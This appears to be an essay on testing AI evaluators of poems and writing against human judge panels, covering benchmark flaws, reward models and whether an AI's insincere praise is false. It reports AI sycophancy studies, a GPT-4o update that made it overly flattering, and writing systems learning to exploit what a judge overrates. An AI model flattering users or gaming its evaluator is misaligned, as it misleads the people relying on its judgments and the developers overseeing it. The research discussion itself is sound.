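The organiser first chooses her judges as she would for any panel, before she sees their verdicts. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes an attempt at this for WritingPreferenceBench, a collection of creative writing in English and Chinese. The 11 annotators, hired through a professional service, each had to critique sample texts, justify the critique and show knowledge of several genres. They then took eight hours of training, which included 50 practice examples with agreed answers and discussion of their disagreements. The training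 probably made them more consistent, though they may have picked up the trainers' taste, as the MFA-trained readers may have picked up their teachers'.

Each judge then reads two poems on the same subject, without the poets' names and in random order, and says which is better. The AI system compares each pair twice, once in each order. Comparisons are safer than marks out of five because an evaluator may give nearly everything full marks. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, had people and an AI judge rate 100 stories by human writers and 100 by AI systems. The AI judge gave every AI story 5 out of 5 for creativity, so its marks could not separate good AI stories from bad ones. The people gave the AI stories an average of 3.3 and the human stories 3.2, which was not a reliable difference.

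The wording of the question matters too. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) compared AI judges before and after the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. All of them passed a basic competence check when asked which of two stories was better, but only the raw models passed when asked which was more creative.

A detailed marking scheme can hide what the judges are rewarding. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, analysed the marks that three students of Korean language and literature gave to 30 essays, using 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. The AI essays scored 18 points higher on average than the school students' essays. The panel's average total had a reliability of 0.82, where 1 is perfect. But spelling and a suitably formal style accounted for 45 per cent of the gap, while reliability was only 0.41 for creative content and 0.23 for natural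 phrasing. An AI evaluator might therefore match such totals fairly well by checking spelling. An organiser who wants to know which essay is better should ask the judges for an overall verdict and keep the marks for each criterion separate.

With five judges, she takes the majority's choice for each pair but excludes pairs on which they split three to two, because those differences may be blameless. The AI system's score is the percentage of the remaining pairs on which it chose the same poem as the majority. Guessing would score about 50 per cent.

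### The highest possible score

Even a perfect evaluator would not score 100 per cent, because the judges make mistakes. Suppose that every pair has a correct answer, the joint verdict that true judges would reach, and that each judge on the panel matches it on 80 per cent of pairs. Suppose also that the judges' mistakes are independent, so that one judge's mistake makes another's no more likely. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

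0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

They therefore agree on 68 per cent of pairs. A majority of five is right when five, four or three of them are right:

0.8⁵ + (5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2) + (10 × 0.8³ × 0.2²) ≈ 0.94

A perfect evaluator would score 80 per cent against one judge, because it would disagree with her whenever she was wrong. It would score 94 per cent against the majority verdict of five judges, which would also sometimes be wrong. If the organiser excluded pairs on which the judges split three to two, the evaluator would score 99 per cent, but the test would lose about a quarter of its pairs.

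The same arithmetic works for imperfect evaluators, provided that their mistakes are independent of the judges' mistakes.

| How often the evaluator is right | Score against one judge | Score against a majority of five | Score without three-to-two splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 94% | 99% |
| 90% | 74% | 85% | 89% |
| 80% | 68% | 77% | 79% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In this example, an evaluator that agrees with one judge 74 per cent of the time is right more often than that judge, although the score looks mediocre. People sometimes praise an AI system for agreeing with human judges as often as the judges agree with one another. Here that rate is 68 per cent, and a system that matched it would be as good as one judge and much worse than the panel.

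The organiser never sees the correct answers, so she has to estimate her judges' accuracy from how often they agree. If two of them agree on 68 per cent of pairs, she can infer that each is right 80 per cent of the time. A shared bias invalidates this inference. Suppose all five judges have learned to distrust adjectives, and on one pair in five this makes them all choose the worse poem. On the remaining pairs, they all choose the better one. Each judge is still right 80 per cent of the time, but they agree on every pair, so the organiser will conclude that they never make mistakes.

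A perfect evaluator would score only 80 per cent against these judges, while an AI system with the same dislike of adjectives would score 100 per cent. Adding judges from the same school would not help, and there are no split pairs to set aside because the judges agree on every pair. The organiser needs judges who trained in different places, so that their biases may show up as disagreement.

Blameless differences also undermine the reasoning, because some pairs have no correct answer. Suppose true judges divide evenly over an elegy and an ode. Five of them, picked at random, would still favour one poem by at least four to one in 37.5 per cent of such cases. Those pairs would pass the organiser's filter, though an evaluator could only guess at them. If she had nine judges and required at least eight to agree, only about 4 per cent would pass.

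### A taste benchmark and its three faults

In October 2026, *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* reported a pilot of this kind of test, called TasteBench. It had 250 pairs: 80 of images such as posters and photographs, 60 of brand designs, 60 from books and 50 of technical work such as software diagrams. Three human experts judged every pair. They had to choose the item that was better crafted, more coherent and more appropriate to its brief, regardless of how popular it might be. All three agreed on 247 pairs, and the three pairs they disagreed on were images.

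The first fault was the order of the items. The item the experts preferred came first in 95.6 per cent of pairs, and in every pair outside the image category, so a program that always chose the first item would have scored 95.6 per cent without looking at either. Some filenames also contained words that revealed the answer, and a program that relied on them scored 91.2 per cent.

Both faults can be fixed. The researchers wrote a tool that shuffles the items. On a subset of 107 pairs, it reduced the share with the preferred item first from 91.6 to 49.5 per cent. Removing the telltale words from the filenames should fix the other fault.

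The third fault was that most of the pairs were too easy. The researchers shuffled the items before they tested five AI models, so a program that went only by position would have scored about 47 per cent. All five models scored 100 per cent on books, brands and technical work, and between 84 and 91 per cent on images. The researchers recommend treating a category in which every model gets full marks as unmeasured, and they sensibly do not conclude that AI has mastered book design. They say the next version needs harder pairs.

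Most pairs in TasteBench have an obvious winner, like Hume's comparison of Milton with Ogilby. The researchers built many pairs with a winner in mind, and the experts chose the intended winner in all 225 pairs that the researchers checked. The researchers tried to find harder cases for the 107-pair subset, but the models still scored 100 per cent outside the image category. Their scores on the images fell to between 68 and 83 per cent, partly because the researchers had selected images that the models got wrong.

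The experts may also have lacked the practice Hume required in the particular art being judged. The same three people judged book covers, logos and software diagrams, and few people are likely to have much practice in all three. The paper identifies the experts only by number.

The pilot left three planned tests undone. One would have compared the experts' verdicts with clicks and other signs of engagement, to see where popularity and quality differ. Another would have asked judges and models to apply the standards of a particular period or social group, such as those of poster design around the year 2000. The third would have tested calibration, or how closely an evaluator's confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated evaluator is 70 per cent sure of each of a hundred verdicts, about 70 should be right. Calibration would help the poet, who could give less weight to low-confidence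 verdicts.

In *DesignTaste*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used 403 works from two design competitions, so qualified judges had already assessed them. They wrote a brief for each work, had six AI systems design something to the same brief, and then had a single AI judge score everything. One system, ArtArk, averaged higher than the prizewinners. Either ArtArk designs better than the prizewinners or the AI judge's taste differs from the competition juries', and only a human panel could tell us which. The benchmark's code comes from an account called ArtArk-AI, which is another reason to want outside judges.

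### AI judges of creative writing

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tests AI evaluators against the votes of Reddit users rather than the judgments of experts. It contains 2,480 pairs of stories posted on a Reddit forum in response to the same prompt, and counts the story with more votes as the better one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most accurate general-purpose model tested, agreed with the voters on 73 per cent of pairs, and smaller models trained on similar pairs reached 78 per cent. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports 79 per cent for a larger trained model on 1,000 held-out pairs from the same collection.

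These scores measure agreement with Reddit users. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and noticed that the winners often had a surprising twist or a clever joke. Such stories may well be good, but they also have the kind of beauty that Hume thought might please at first and then grow dull.

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, combined five sets of comparisons into the Writing Quality Benchmark. Experts supplied 2,770 of its 4,729 verdicts, and members of the public the rest. General-purpose models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, did little better than guessing. One model chose an AI imitation of Annie Ernaux over a passage by Ernaux herself. A specialised model, trained on AI-written passages and professional writers' edits of them, did much better, at 74 per cent.

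That 74 per cent mixes expert and public verdicts, and some of the pairs compare a person's writing with an AI system's. If experts usually prefer the person's, a judge can score well on those pairs by recognising machine-written prose. WritingPreferenceBench avoids this problem because AI systems wrote both texts in all its 1,800 pairs. It excludes texts with serious errors and pairs with large differences in length, and includes a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text.

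Fourteen general-purpose models averaged 54 per cent on these pairs, and the best reached 69 per cent in English. One specialised judge, trained to reason before choosing, scored 82 per cent in English and 73 per cent in Chinese. Newer general-purpose models have not done much better. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, June 2026) reports tests on a sample of the pairs. GPT-5.2 scored 53 per cent, or 57 per cent with explicit criteria. GLM-5.1 scored 59 per cent without criteria, and the much smaller Qwen3-32B scored 64 per cent when it could reason first.

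Mistakes by the annotators are unlikely to explain scores in the fifties. If each annotator were right 80 per cent of the time, a majority of three would be right about 90 per cent of the time, so a perfect evaluator would score about 90 per cent. But a larger panel might divide on many of these pairs. A majority of two out of three can easily arise by chance, and an evaluator should not lose marks for failing to predict it.

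Testing whether the evaluator repeats its own judgments can help separate these possibilities. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) compared an AI evaluator with human reviewers on 30 pairs of creative texts. They agreed on which text followed its instructions better in 63 per cent of pairs, but on which was better written in only 40 per cent. (Reviewers could declare a tie, so guessing would not have produced 50 per cent agreement.) When the researchers reversed the order of the texts, the evaluator kept the same preference about quality 83 per cent of the time, so its disagreement with the reviewers was not mainly due to inconsistency. However, only one reviewer read each pair, so we don't know whether two reviewers would have agreed with each other more often than the evaluator agreed with one.

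### Has human feedback industrialised Hume's standard?

Developers already use people's verdicts on a vast scale to train AI systems, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare two answers to the same request, and a second AI system, the reward model, learns to predict which answer raters will prefer. The developers then train the first system to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Artificial Aesthetics* describes this as "effectively industrializing Hume's standard", though it says only that the raters are "presumably" experts.

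Members of the public may not be able to stand in for experts. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared ratings of summaries by experts, the public and two AI judges. The public's ratings of coherence, consistency and relevance agreed with the experts' ratings much less than the AI judges' ratings did. If raters struggle to judge whether a summary is coherent, pooling thousands of their ratings will not produce Hume's joint verdict on a poem.

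Hume wanted critics to know the best work of each kind. A rater may make more comparisons in a year than most critics make in a lifetime, but mostly sees AI-written answers, some of them bad. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu point out that raters usually have to choose one of two answers even if they think both are poor. Someone who saw only coarse paintings and had to keep choosing between them might come to prefer the brighter colours, like Hume's inexperienced admirer. A rater may also read each answer only once, and so never find out which of its attractive qualities grow dull on rereading.

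Hiding the names of the AI systems removes one source of prejudice, but the rater's employer can still affect her verdicts. She has a reason to hurry if the company pays by the comparison, and a reason to guess what other raters will say if it checks her verdicts against theirs. She also needs good sense to judge whether an answer serves its purpose, and this is hard when a stranger made the request. She may have to guess whether he wanted a poem for a magazine or for his sister's wedding.

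Delicacy is the hardest quality to find evidence of. *Beyond Correctness* tested four reward models of a common type on WritingPreferenceBench, and their accuracy averaged 53 per cent. The paper concludes that training on human feedback mostly teaches models to detect errors, which the benchmark's makers had largely removed from the texts. This is plausible, but one of the four models was built to judge mathematics, so its failure at poetry shows little about the raters.

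The experiment in *Artificial Aesthetics* suggests that ordinary users may not separate beauty from usefulness when they rate text. In it, 117 Americans who had previously used AI rated explanations, emails and travel advice. Their ratings of clarity and prose quality tended to rise and fall together, and a single factor accounted for 63 per cent of the variation across all their ratings. A reward model trained on such ratings would have trouble distinguishing a beautiful answer from a clear one. People might make the distinction more easily with poems than with emails to a manager.

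Pooling also changes the verdicts. Reward models often use a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, which gives each text a single score:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(B's score − A's score))

If two poems have equal scores, the chance that a rater prefers either one is one half. If 60 per cent of raters prefer a florid poem to a plain one, the florid poem's score will be about 0.4 higher. A system trained to maximise the score will then tend to write florid poems for everyone, including the 40 per cent who prefer plain ones, unless the developers act to preserve variety. If true judges divided 60 to 40, the comparison would remain unsettled. The formula also cannot represent a circular ranking, in which A is preferred to B, B to C and C to A, because A's score would have to be both higher and lower than C's.

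All this concerns approval, where a rater reads two texts and says which she prefers. Engagement is what people do with a text, such as clicking on it, sharing it or reading to the end, and they may do these things because it makes them angry. Reddit votes fall between the two, because a vote usually expresses approval but a story's total also depends on how many people saw it. Fein and colleagues therefore used only pairs in which the winning story was posted later, so that it couldn't have won by having more time to collect votes. They also found that the winner was longer in 65 per cent of pairs, and removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. Without the timing correction, a trained judge's accuracy levelled off at 65 per cent, lower than with the corrected pairs.

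A developer could come closer to Hume's standard by hiring experienced readers, giving them time to reread, letting them reject both texts, and recording where they disagree. This would cost far more per verdict, and Hume would probably say there are too few true judges to staff an industry.

### From the test to a new poem

If an AI system scores 90 per cent against a well-chosen panel on 250 pairs, the organiser can expect it to match similar panels about as often on similar works, give or take 4 percentage points depending on which pairs she used. If only 50 of the pairs were sonnets, the margin for sonnets alone would be about 8 points. Scores in small categories can be misleading. In WritingPreferenceBench, one model scored 18 per cent on Chinese poetry and another scored 82 per cent, but nearly all the models' scores in that category are multiples of one eleventh. This suggests that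 there were only 11 pairs, so the gap between the two models was about seven pairs.

The poet could not learn from the score whether his poem is excellent, because the test shows only that the system can pick the better of two poems. The organiser could fix this by including some poems that the panel agrees are just good enough to publish. If the system reliably ranks new poems above or below these, its ranking of a single poem gives some indication of how good that poem is.

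She should also keep the pairs she set aside, because a system could score 90 per cent on the settled pairs and still fail to predict which pairs divide people. An evaluator that names a winner in every pair will sometimes rate one poem as better when true judges would be divided. To test for this, she could ask the system to estimate what percentage of the panel would prefer each poem, and compare its estimates with the votes.

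A correct verdict can come with bad reasons, especially when there are only two verdicts to choose from. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, trained AI judges to explain their choices between answers to general requests. Another AI model compared the explanations with critiques by people. When the training rewarded only correct choices, the main argument was unreliable in 26 per cent of the cases where the judge chose correctly. Rewarding good explanations as well reduced this to 17 per cent. If the poet will use the system's comments to revise his poem, the organiser should test its reasons separately, for example by planting a repeated stanza and checking whether the system finds it.

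The greatest danger is that new works will differ from those in the test. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study, an evaluator that always chose human passages over AI ones would have agreed with the experts on 82.7 per cent of pairs at first, but on only 38 per cent after the AI system was trained on whole books.

Using an AI evaluator to train a writing system may change the kind of work it has to judge. Raychev and colleagues used AI judges to train systems that write stories. Judges that reasoned before choosing were more accurate on stories by people than judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight comparisons, the judges that answered immediately produced the better writing system, according to a larger AI judge. The two kinds of judge had also been trained differently. No person rated the stories in these comparisons, so it is unclear whether readers would have agreed. Still,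 a system trained to score well with a judge can learn to produce whatever that judge overrates, and its stories can become quite unlike the ones on which the judge proved accurate.

An organiser who uses an AI evaluator for a poetry prize faces a milder version of this problem if poets learn what kinds of poem it ranks highly. She can guard against this by sending the panel a fresh sample of entries each year. The sample should include some of the system's highest-ranked poems, because poems that exploit its weaknesses would be concentrated there, and some that it rejected, because these may include a poem unlike anything in the test.

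## When would an AI system's insincere praise be false?

A system that can pick the better of two poems as well as a good panel can might still tell both poets that their work is excellent. Suppose it has estimated that experienced judges would find one of the poems mediocre. If that estimate is the system's opinion of the poem, its praise of that poem is insincere. Whether the praise is also false depends on what makes a poem excellent.

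### From the joint verdict to a falsehood

Hume's joint verdict suggests an argument that the praise is false:

1. To call a poem excellent is to state that it meets a certain standard of quality.
2. The joint verdict of true judges determines whether a poem meets that standard.
3. Their joint verdict is that this poem does not meet it.
4. So the praise is false.

The conclusion follows from premises that don't refer to the speaker's opinion, so the argument applies equally to sincere and insincere praise, whether from a friend or a machine. Insincerity matters only because, if a system judges poems well, its low opinion of a poem is evidence that the poem is weak.

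Premise 1 fails if simple expressivists are right that praise expresses an attitude and describes nothing. The system would then say nothing false in calling the poem excellent, though it could still mislead the poet about its opinion. But praise usually includes more specific claims, such as that the metre is regular throughout or that a magazine would publish the poem, and those can be false on any theory of beauty.

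Even someone who thinks verdicts can be true or false may reject premise 1 for some remarks. A teacher who says "Excellent!" when a pupil hands in a poem may mean only that the pupil has finished on time. An AI system may also be unable to assert anything, if asserting something means taking responsibility for its truth. But a sentence can be false without anyone asserting it. If a computer fault makes a station's display board show the wrong departure time, what the board shows is false even though nobody has vouched for it.

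Premise 2 depends on a theory of aesthetic truth. Realists would replace it with the weaker claim that the judges' verdict is good evidence, and conclude that the praise is probably false. Error theorists would call the praise false whatever the judges thought. Goldman's relativism is harder to apply here because it appeals to ideal critics who share the speaker's taste, and an AI system that has learned from millions of readers may have no particular taste of its own. We could use the poet's taste instead, since he will rely on the answer. Whether the same sentence is true might then depend on which poet the system says it to.

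Premise 3 is about a particular poem, and a good panel can provide evidence for it. Without that evidence, we may not know whether the praise is false. If true judges would be divided, premise 3 is wrong.

An evaluator can avoid the disputes over premises 1 and 2 by saying something more specific, such as "A panel of experienced readers would give this poem at least 8 out of 10." This prediction can be false even if there are no facts about beauty.

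### Insincere praise can be true

Suppose "excellent" just means that the panel's average score would be at least 8 out of 10. An AI evaluator tells four poets that their poems are excellent.

| Poem | Score the evaluator expects | Score the panel would give | The praise is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elegy | 9 | 9 | Sincere and true |
| Ballad | 9 | 5 | Sincere and false |
| Limerick | 5 | 5 | Insincere and false |
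| Sonnet | 5 | 9 | Insincere and true |

The evaluator correctly judges the elegy to be good. It overrates the ballad because it gives too much weight to florid images. It judges the limerick to be weak but praises it anyway, because people rated flattering answers more highly during its training.

Suppose an AI evaluator is given a fine sonnet whose rhythm deliberately breaks down in the last line. The evaluator learned from more regular sonnets, so it takes the break for a mistake and expects the poem to get a low score. It calls the poem excellent only to please the author, so its praise is insincere even though it happens to be true.

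An honest evaluator with equally poor judgment would have told this author that his sonnet was weak. He would then have known the evaluator's opinion but been wrong about his poem. The insincere praise left him with the correct view of the poem, but he is mistaken about what the evaluator thought of it and will probably trust the evaluator too much next time.

A developer who checks praise only against the panel's scores will catch the false praise of the ballad and the limerick but miss the insincere praise of the sonnet. If she checks it only against the evaluator's own estimates, she will catch the insincere praise of the limerick and the sonnet but miss the false praise of the ballad.

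### How likely is the praise to be false?

The evaluator's reliability determines how often its insincere praise will happen to be true. Suppose it expects a poem to score 6.5, and its errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. This means that the panel's score will be within one point of the estimate about two-thirds of the time. For the poem to be excellent, the panel would have to score it at least 1.5 points higher than the evaluator expects:

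(8 − 6.5) ÷ 1 = 1.5 standard deviations

About 93 per cent of a normal distribution lies below that point, so if the evaluator calls the poem excellent, there is about a 93 per cent chance that the praise is false.

The probability changes with the estimate and with the size of the evaluator's errors:

| Score the evaluator expects | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 2 |
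|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Almost 100% | 99.9% | 93% |
| 6.5 | 99.9% | 93% | 77% |
| 7.5 | 84% | 69% | 60% |

A very accurate evaluator that expects 6.5 and says "excellent" is almost certain to say something false. If its errors are four times as large, the praise is true nearly a quarter of the time. The last column is rough, because a normal distribution allows scores above 10 and the panel does not. Mild exaggeration is also less likely to be false than gross flattery. An evaluator that expects 7.5 and says "excellent" exaggerates only a little, and the panel may well like the poem more than the evaluator expected.

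When the evaluator's estimate is below 8, it is more confident that the praise is false than that it is true, so the praise is insincere on Marsili's proposal. If the evaluator is also well calibrated, its insincere praise will be false more often than not.

This holds on average, but it can fail for a particular kind of poem. Suppose the evaluator underrates unrhymed poems by two points. When it predicts a score of 6.5 for an unrhymed poem, the panel's scores will centre on 8.5, so calling the poem excellent will be false only 31 per cent of the time. Insincere praise would then usually be true for the poets whose work the evaluator judges least accurately.

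Praise can also be false most of the time because excellent poems are rare. Suppose the panel's scores for a competition's entries average 5, with a standard deviation of 2. Only 7 per cent of the entries would reach 8, so a program that called every entry excellent without reading any would be wrong 93 per cent of the time. It would be wrong about as often in any group of poems picked at random, whereas an evaluator whose errors had a standard deviation of 1 would be wrong about only 16 per cent of the poems it expected to score 9. To find out whether insincerity is a sign of falsehood, a developer should therefore compare how often the praise is false when the evaluator's estimate is low and when it is high.

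### When the judges are divided

An average score may not show that the judges disagreed. Suppose four judges give a poem 9 and three give it 5. The average is 7.3, so the poem is not excellent by the definition used above, although most of the judges think it is. Under the three-way rule, its excellence is unsettled because only some judges gave it 8 or more, so calling it excellent is neither true nor false.

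The praise can still mislead the poet. If the evaluator thinks little of the poem, he will wrongly believe that the evaluator liked it. He will probably also assume that most experienced readers would agree with the praise. An evaluator that expects the judges to disagree should tell him that some good readers would love the poem and others would find it mannered. This is also more useful than a compliment, because he can look for an editor who shares the taste of the first group.

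On the traditional definition, whether the evaluator lied depends on how it expected the judges to respond. If it expected them to disagree with each other, it did not believe its praise was false, so it did not lie. If it wrongly expected all seven to reject the poem, it lied, even though its praise was not false.

### What is the system's own view?

We can stipulate what an imaginary evaluator thinks of a poem. To estimate what a real AI system thinks, we could ask it for a score when no author seems to be involved. If it gives an anonymous poem 5 out of 10 but calls the same poem excellent when a user says he wrote it, the praise may not reflect its real opinion.

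Another possible explanation is that the system's assessment itself changes when it learns that the author is asking, which would make the system prejudiced in Hume's sense but not insincere. The system may also have no settled opinion. If it gives the anonymous poem 5, 7 or 8 depending on how someone words the question, its praise is more like that of the reader who has only skimmed the poem and wants to be nice.

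Researchers can also look for a system's opinion in its internal activity. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* describes an experiment in which two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, scored 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The researchers recorded each model's activity just before it gave a score, and used a sparse autoencoder to break this activity into simpler features. For each criterion, they kept a few dozen features that were unusually common either for summaries that experts had rated highly or for those they had rated poorly. They then trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to predict the experts' ratings from those features.

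In seven of eight comparisons (two models on four criteria), the probe agreed with the experts better than the model's own score did, although both differences for relevance were small enough to be due to chance. The largest differences were for fluency. On a measure of agreement similar to kappa, Gemma's fluency scores reached −0.42 and Qwen's −0.11, both worse than chance, while the probes reached 0.56 and 0.60.

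The probes show that a model's activity contains information about a summary's quality, but not that the model has used it to form an opinion. The researchers trained the probes on the experts' ratings, so the probes could learn to detect quality even if the model had not judged it, just as a doctor can learn to recognise a fever from a patient's flushed face even if the patient has no idea what his temperature is. The results therefore don't establish that the models knew how good the summaries were and reported something else. Training does not explain the whole difference between the probes' performance and the models', because the probes still did better when the researchers gave the models' own scores a similar statistical adjustment. But the researchers acknowledge that they did not show that the models use the features the probes detect when they choose a score.

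The models also had nobody to flatter, since no author was asking about the summaries. Part of the problem with fluency may have come from instructing the models to look for formatting problems in summaries that were all in lower case. A model that marked down a fluent summary for its missing capitals may have been sincerely answering a slightly different question. Untrained human raters also agreed with the experts less than chance would predict.

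A better test for insincerity would be to train the probe to predict the scores a system gives to anonymous work, and then use it when the author is present. If the probe still indicated a 5 while the system told the author his poem was excellent, this would be fairly good evidence of insincerity. If the reading rose to 9 as well, prejudice would be more likely. The test would work only if the probe stayed reliable when the conversation changed, and only someone with access to the system's internal activity could run it.

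### Praise that exceeds what is deserved

AI researchers call a system sycophantic when it says what will please the user at the expense of accuracy. In ordinary English, the word suggests an insincere flatterer who wants something. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, note that none of the studies they reviewed explicitly measured how people perceive the behaviour. They recommend more neutral terms, such as "agreeableness bias", when researchers have not measured this. This is sensible, because a test can show that a system agrees too readily without showing what it thinks or wants.

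Most of this research is about agreement, but a system can praise an argument extravagantly while disagreeing with it. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues therefore studied praise separately in *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), defining it as sycophantic when it exceeds what the user's contribution and expected ability warrant. Praising a small child for adding 5 and 5 may be appropriate, but a mathematics professor would find the same praise odd.

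They created 13,200 test cases with imaginary users, such as a five-year-old, an engineer or a therapist. Each user offered an answer to a question in mathematics, chemistry or economics, a piece of moral reasoning, or a grand-sounding statement with little meaning. In half of the cases, the user also asked, "What do you think?" An AI annotator then gave each sentence of praise in a model's reply an intensity between 0 and 1, and the researchers added these up. They compared the total with an estimate of how much praise was warranted:

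warranted praise = a ÷ (1 + e^−(b + c × (quality − expected ability)))

Quality and expected ability run from 0 to 1. The researchers chose a, b and c to fit people's judgments about which replies were excessive. They made separate calculations for praise of the person, the effort and the result, then combined them. If a model gave less praise than warranted, they counted the excess as zero.

By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users excessively in 12 per cent of its replies, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did so in 32 per cent. The rates varied widely by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was 41.9 per cent on moral reasoning and 1.3 per cent on economics questions. On moral reasoning, the rates were 53.9 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 67.7 per cent for DeepSeek.

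Two of the researchers also read 1,000 replies from Claude and GPT-5.4. They judged Claude's praise excessive in 29.6 per cent of the moral-reasoning replies and 3.8 per cent of the economics replies. The formula therefore seems to exaggerate the difference between the two subjects, though it is still large. How much praise is too much is partly a matter of taste. Two experienced schoolteachers agreed only moderately with the researchers about which replies contained too much praise (average kappa 0.45), and somewhat better with each other (0.58).

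Claude and Qwen3 30B gave excessive praise more often when the user added "What do you think?". Claude's rate rose from 10.0 to 13.9 per cent, and Qwen3 30B's rose from 20.4 to 37.7 per cent.

The models also failed to adjust their praise enough to what users deserved. Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted the cases into ten groups by how much praise was warranted. From the lowest group to the highest, the average amount warranted rose from 0.04 to 8.12, but GPT-5.4's average praise rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. Users can learn very little from praise that varies so little. Suppose one poem in ten is excellent, and a system calls all of those and half of the others "excellent". Out of 1,000 poems, it would praise 550, of which only 100, or about 18 per cent, would be excellent.

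This standard of deserved praise is quite different from an expert panel's verdict. In mathematics, chemistry and economics, correct answers scored 1 for quality and incorrect answers scored 0. In moral reasoning, the quality score came from a marking scheme. The estimate also takes into account who the user is, whereas a panel judging a poetry prize should not know the authors' names.

Suppose a panel would give a poem 5 out of 10, so its quality is 0.5. With a = 1, b = 0 and c = 5, a child with an expected ability of 0.2 deserves praise of 0.82, and a professional poet with an expected ability of 0.8 deserves 0.18. Telling the child that the poem is excellent might not be excessive, but it would be false if "excellent" means that the panel would give it 8 or more.

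Excessive praise can also be true. In one of the study's examples, an engineer gets a simple sum right and receives warm congratulations on his clean, simple work. The work probably was clean and simple, but he didn't need to hear it. Because the measure adds up every sentence of praise, eight small, accurate compliments can score higher than one large false one.

The part of the study closest to poetry used grand-sounding statements such as "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance." Claude praised this one's "poetic, contemplative quality". The researchers judged the praise excessive in about a quarter of both models' replies to such statements. A panel of poets would probably agree that the statement is empty, but the researchers did not consult one. They also did not test any poems, so we don't know how often these models overpraise poetry.

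The study also does not show how much of the praise was insincere. A model that praises a therapist's shallow moral reasoning may be flattering him, or it may have overrated the reasoning.

### What developers ask for

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have, and holds them to a stricter standard of honesty than many people set for themselves. Under that standard, Claude should not tell even white lies, so it could not say it liked Teresa's dress if it did not.

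Anthropic also wants Claude to give its genuine assessments and to engage critically with people's ideas instead of giving "empty validation". *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* quotes the constitution's advice to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". Claude may still choose what to emphasise and how to say it kindly. For example, it could begin with the poem's best image, as long as the poet does not come away thinking the rest is equally good.

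Praise does not break the rule if both sides know it is a performance. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the constitution, mentions what Anthropic calls "performative assertions", as when Claude plays a character or argues as devil's advocate. If a poet asks Claude to play his most devoted fan, Claude can call the poem excellent without lying.

OpenAI's equivalent document is its Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the new version is organised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A white lie about a poem would seem to break this rule because the system would misrepresent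 its own assessment.

An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec dealt with feedback more directly. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown-up mode* quotes its instruction that models should act as a firm sounding board and not as "a sponge that doles out praise". The new version drops much of the old style guidance, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the two versions similar in philosophy and practice, so OpenAI probably still wants models to behave this way.

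Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character. The difference may matter if a poet asks for only encouragement. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) and its new version both let users explicitly override some defaults. But a system can encourage a poet without lying by telling him only what it likes about the poem and making clear that it has left out its other opinions.

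Models do not always follow these rules. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although the company's published rules prohibited this. The web page for Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the document's ideals.

Neither company needs a theory of taste to forbid insincere praise. A system obeys the rule if it never states a higher opinion of a poem than it holds, and it can do so even if verdicts on poems are neither true nor false. OpenAI's wording also suits an evaluator that predicts what a panel would say, because such an evaluator can truthfully report its prediction and its uncertainty.

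A developer who also wants to prevent sincere but false praise, like the praise of the ballad, has to decide what makes praise true. She could appeal to a theory of taste, or define "excellent" by a particular panel's scores and tell users so.

Knowing how good judges would respond also helps a developer decide whether an answer is evasive. Anthropic considers an answer dishonest if it is deliberately vague or noncommittal in order to placate someone. Suppose Claude tells a poet that readers will disagree about his poem. This is honest if Claude expects good judges to disagree, but if it expects them all to dislike the poem, it is only trying to spare his feelings. The developer can tell which is the case by comparing the answer with Claude's own estimate of the judges' scores, but she needs their actual scores to check whether the estimate is accurate.
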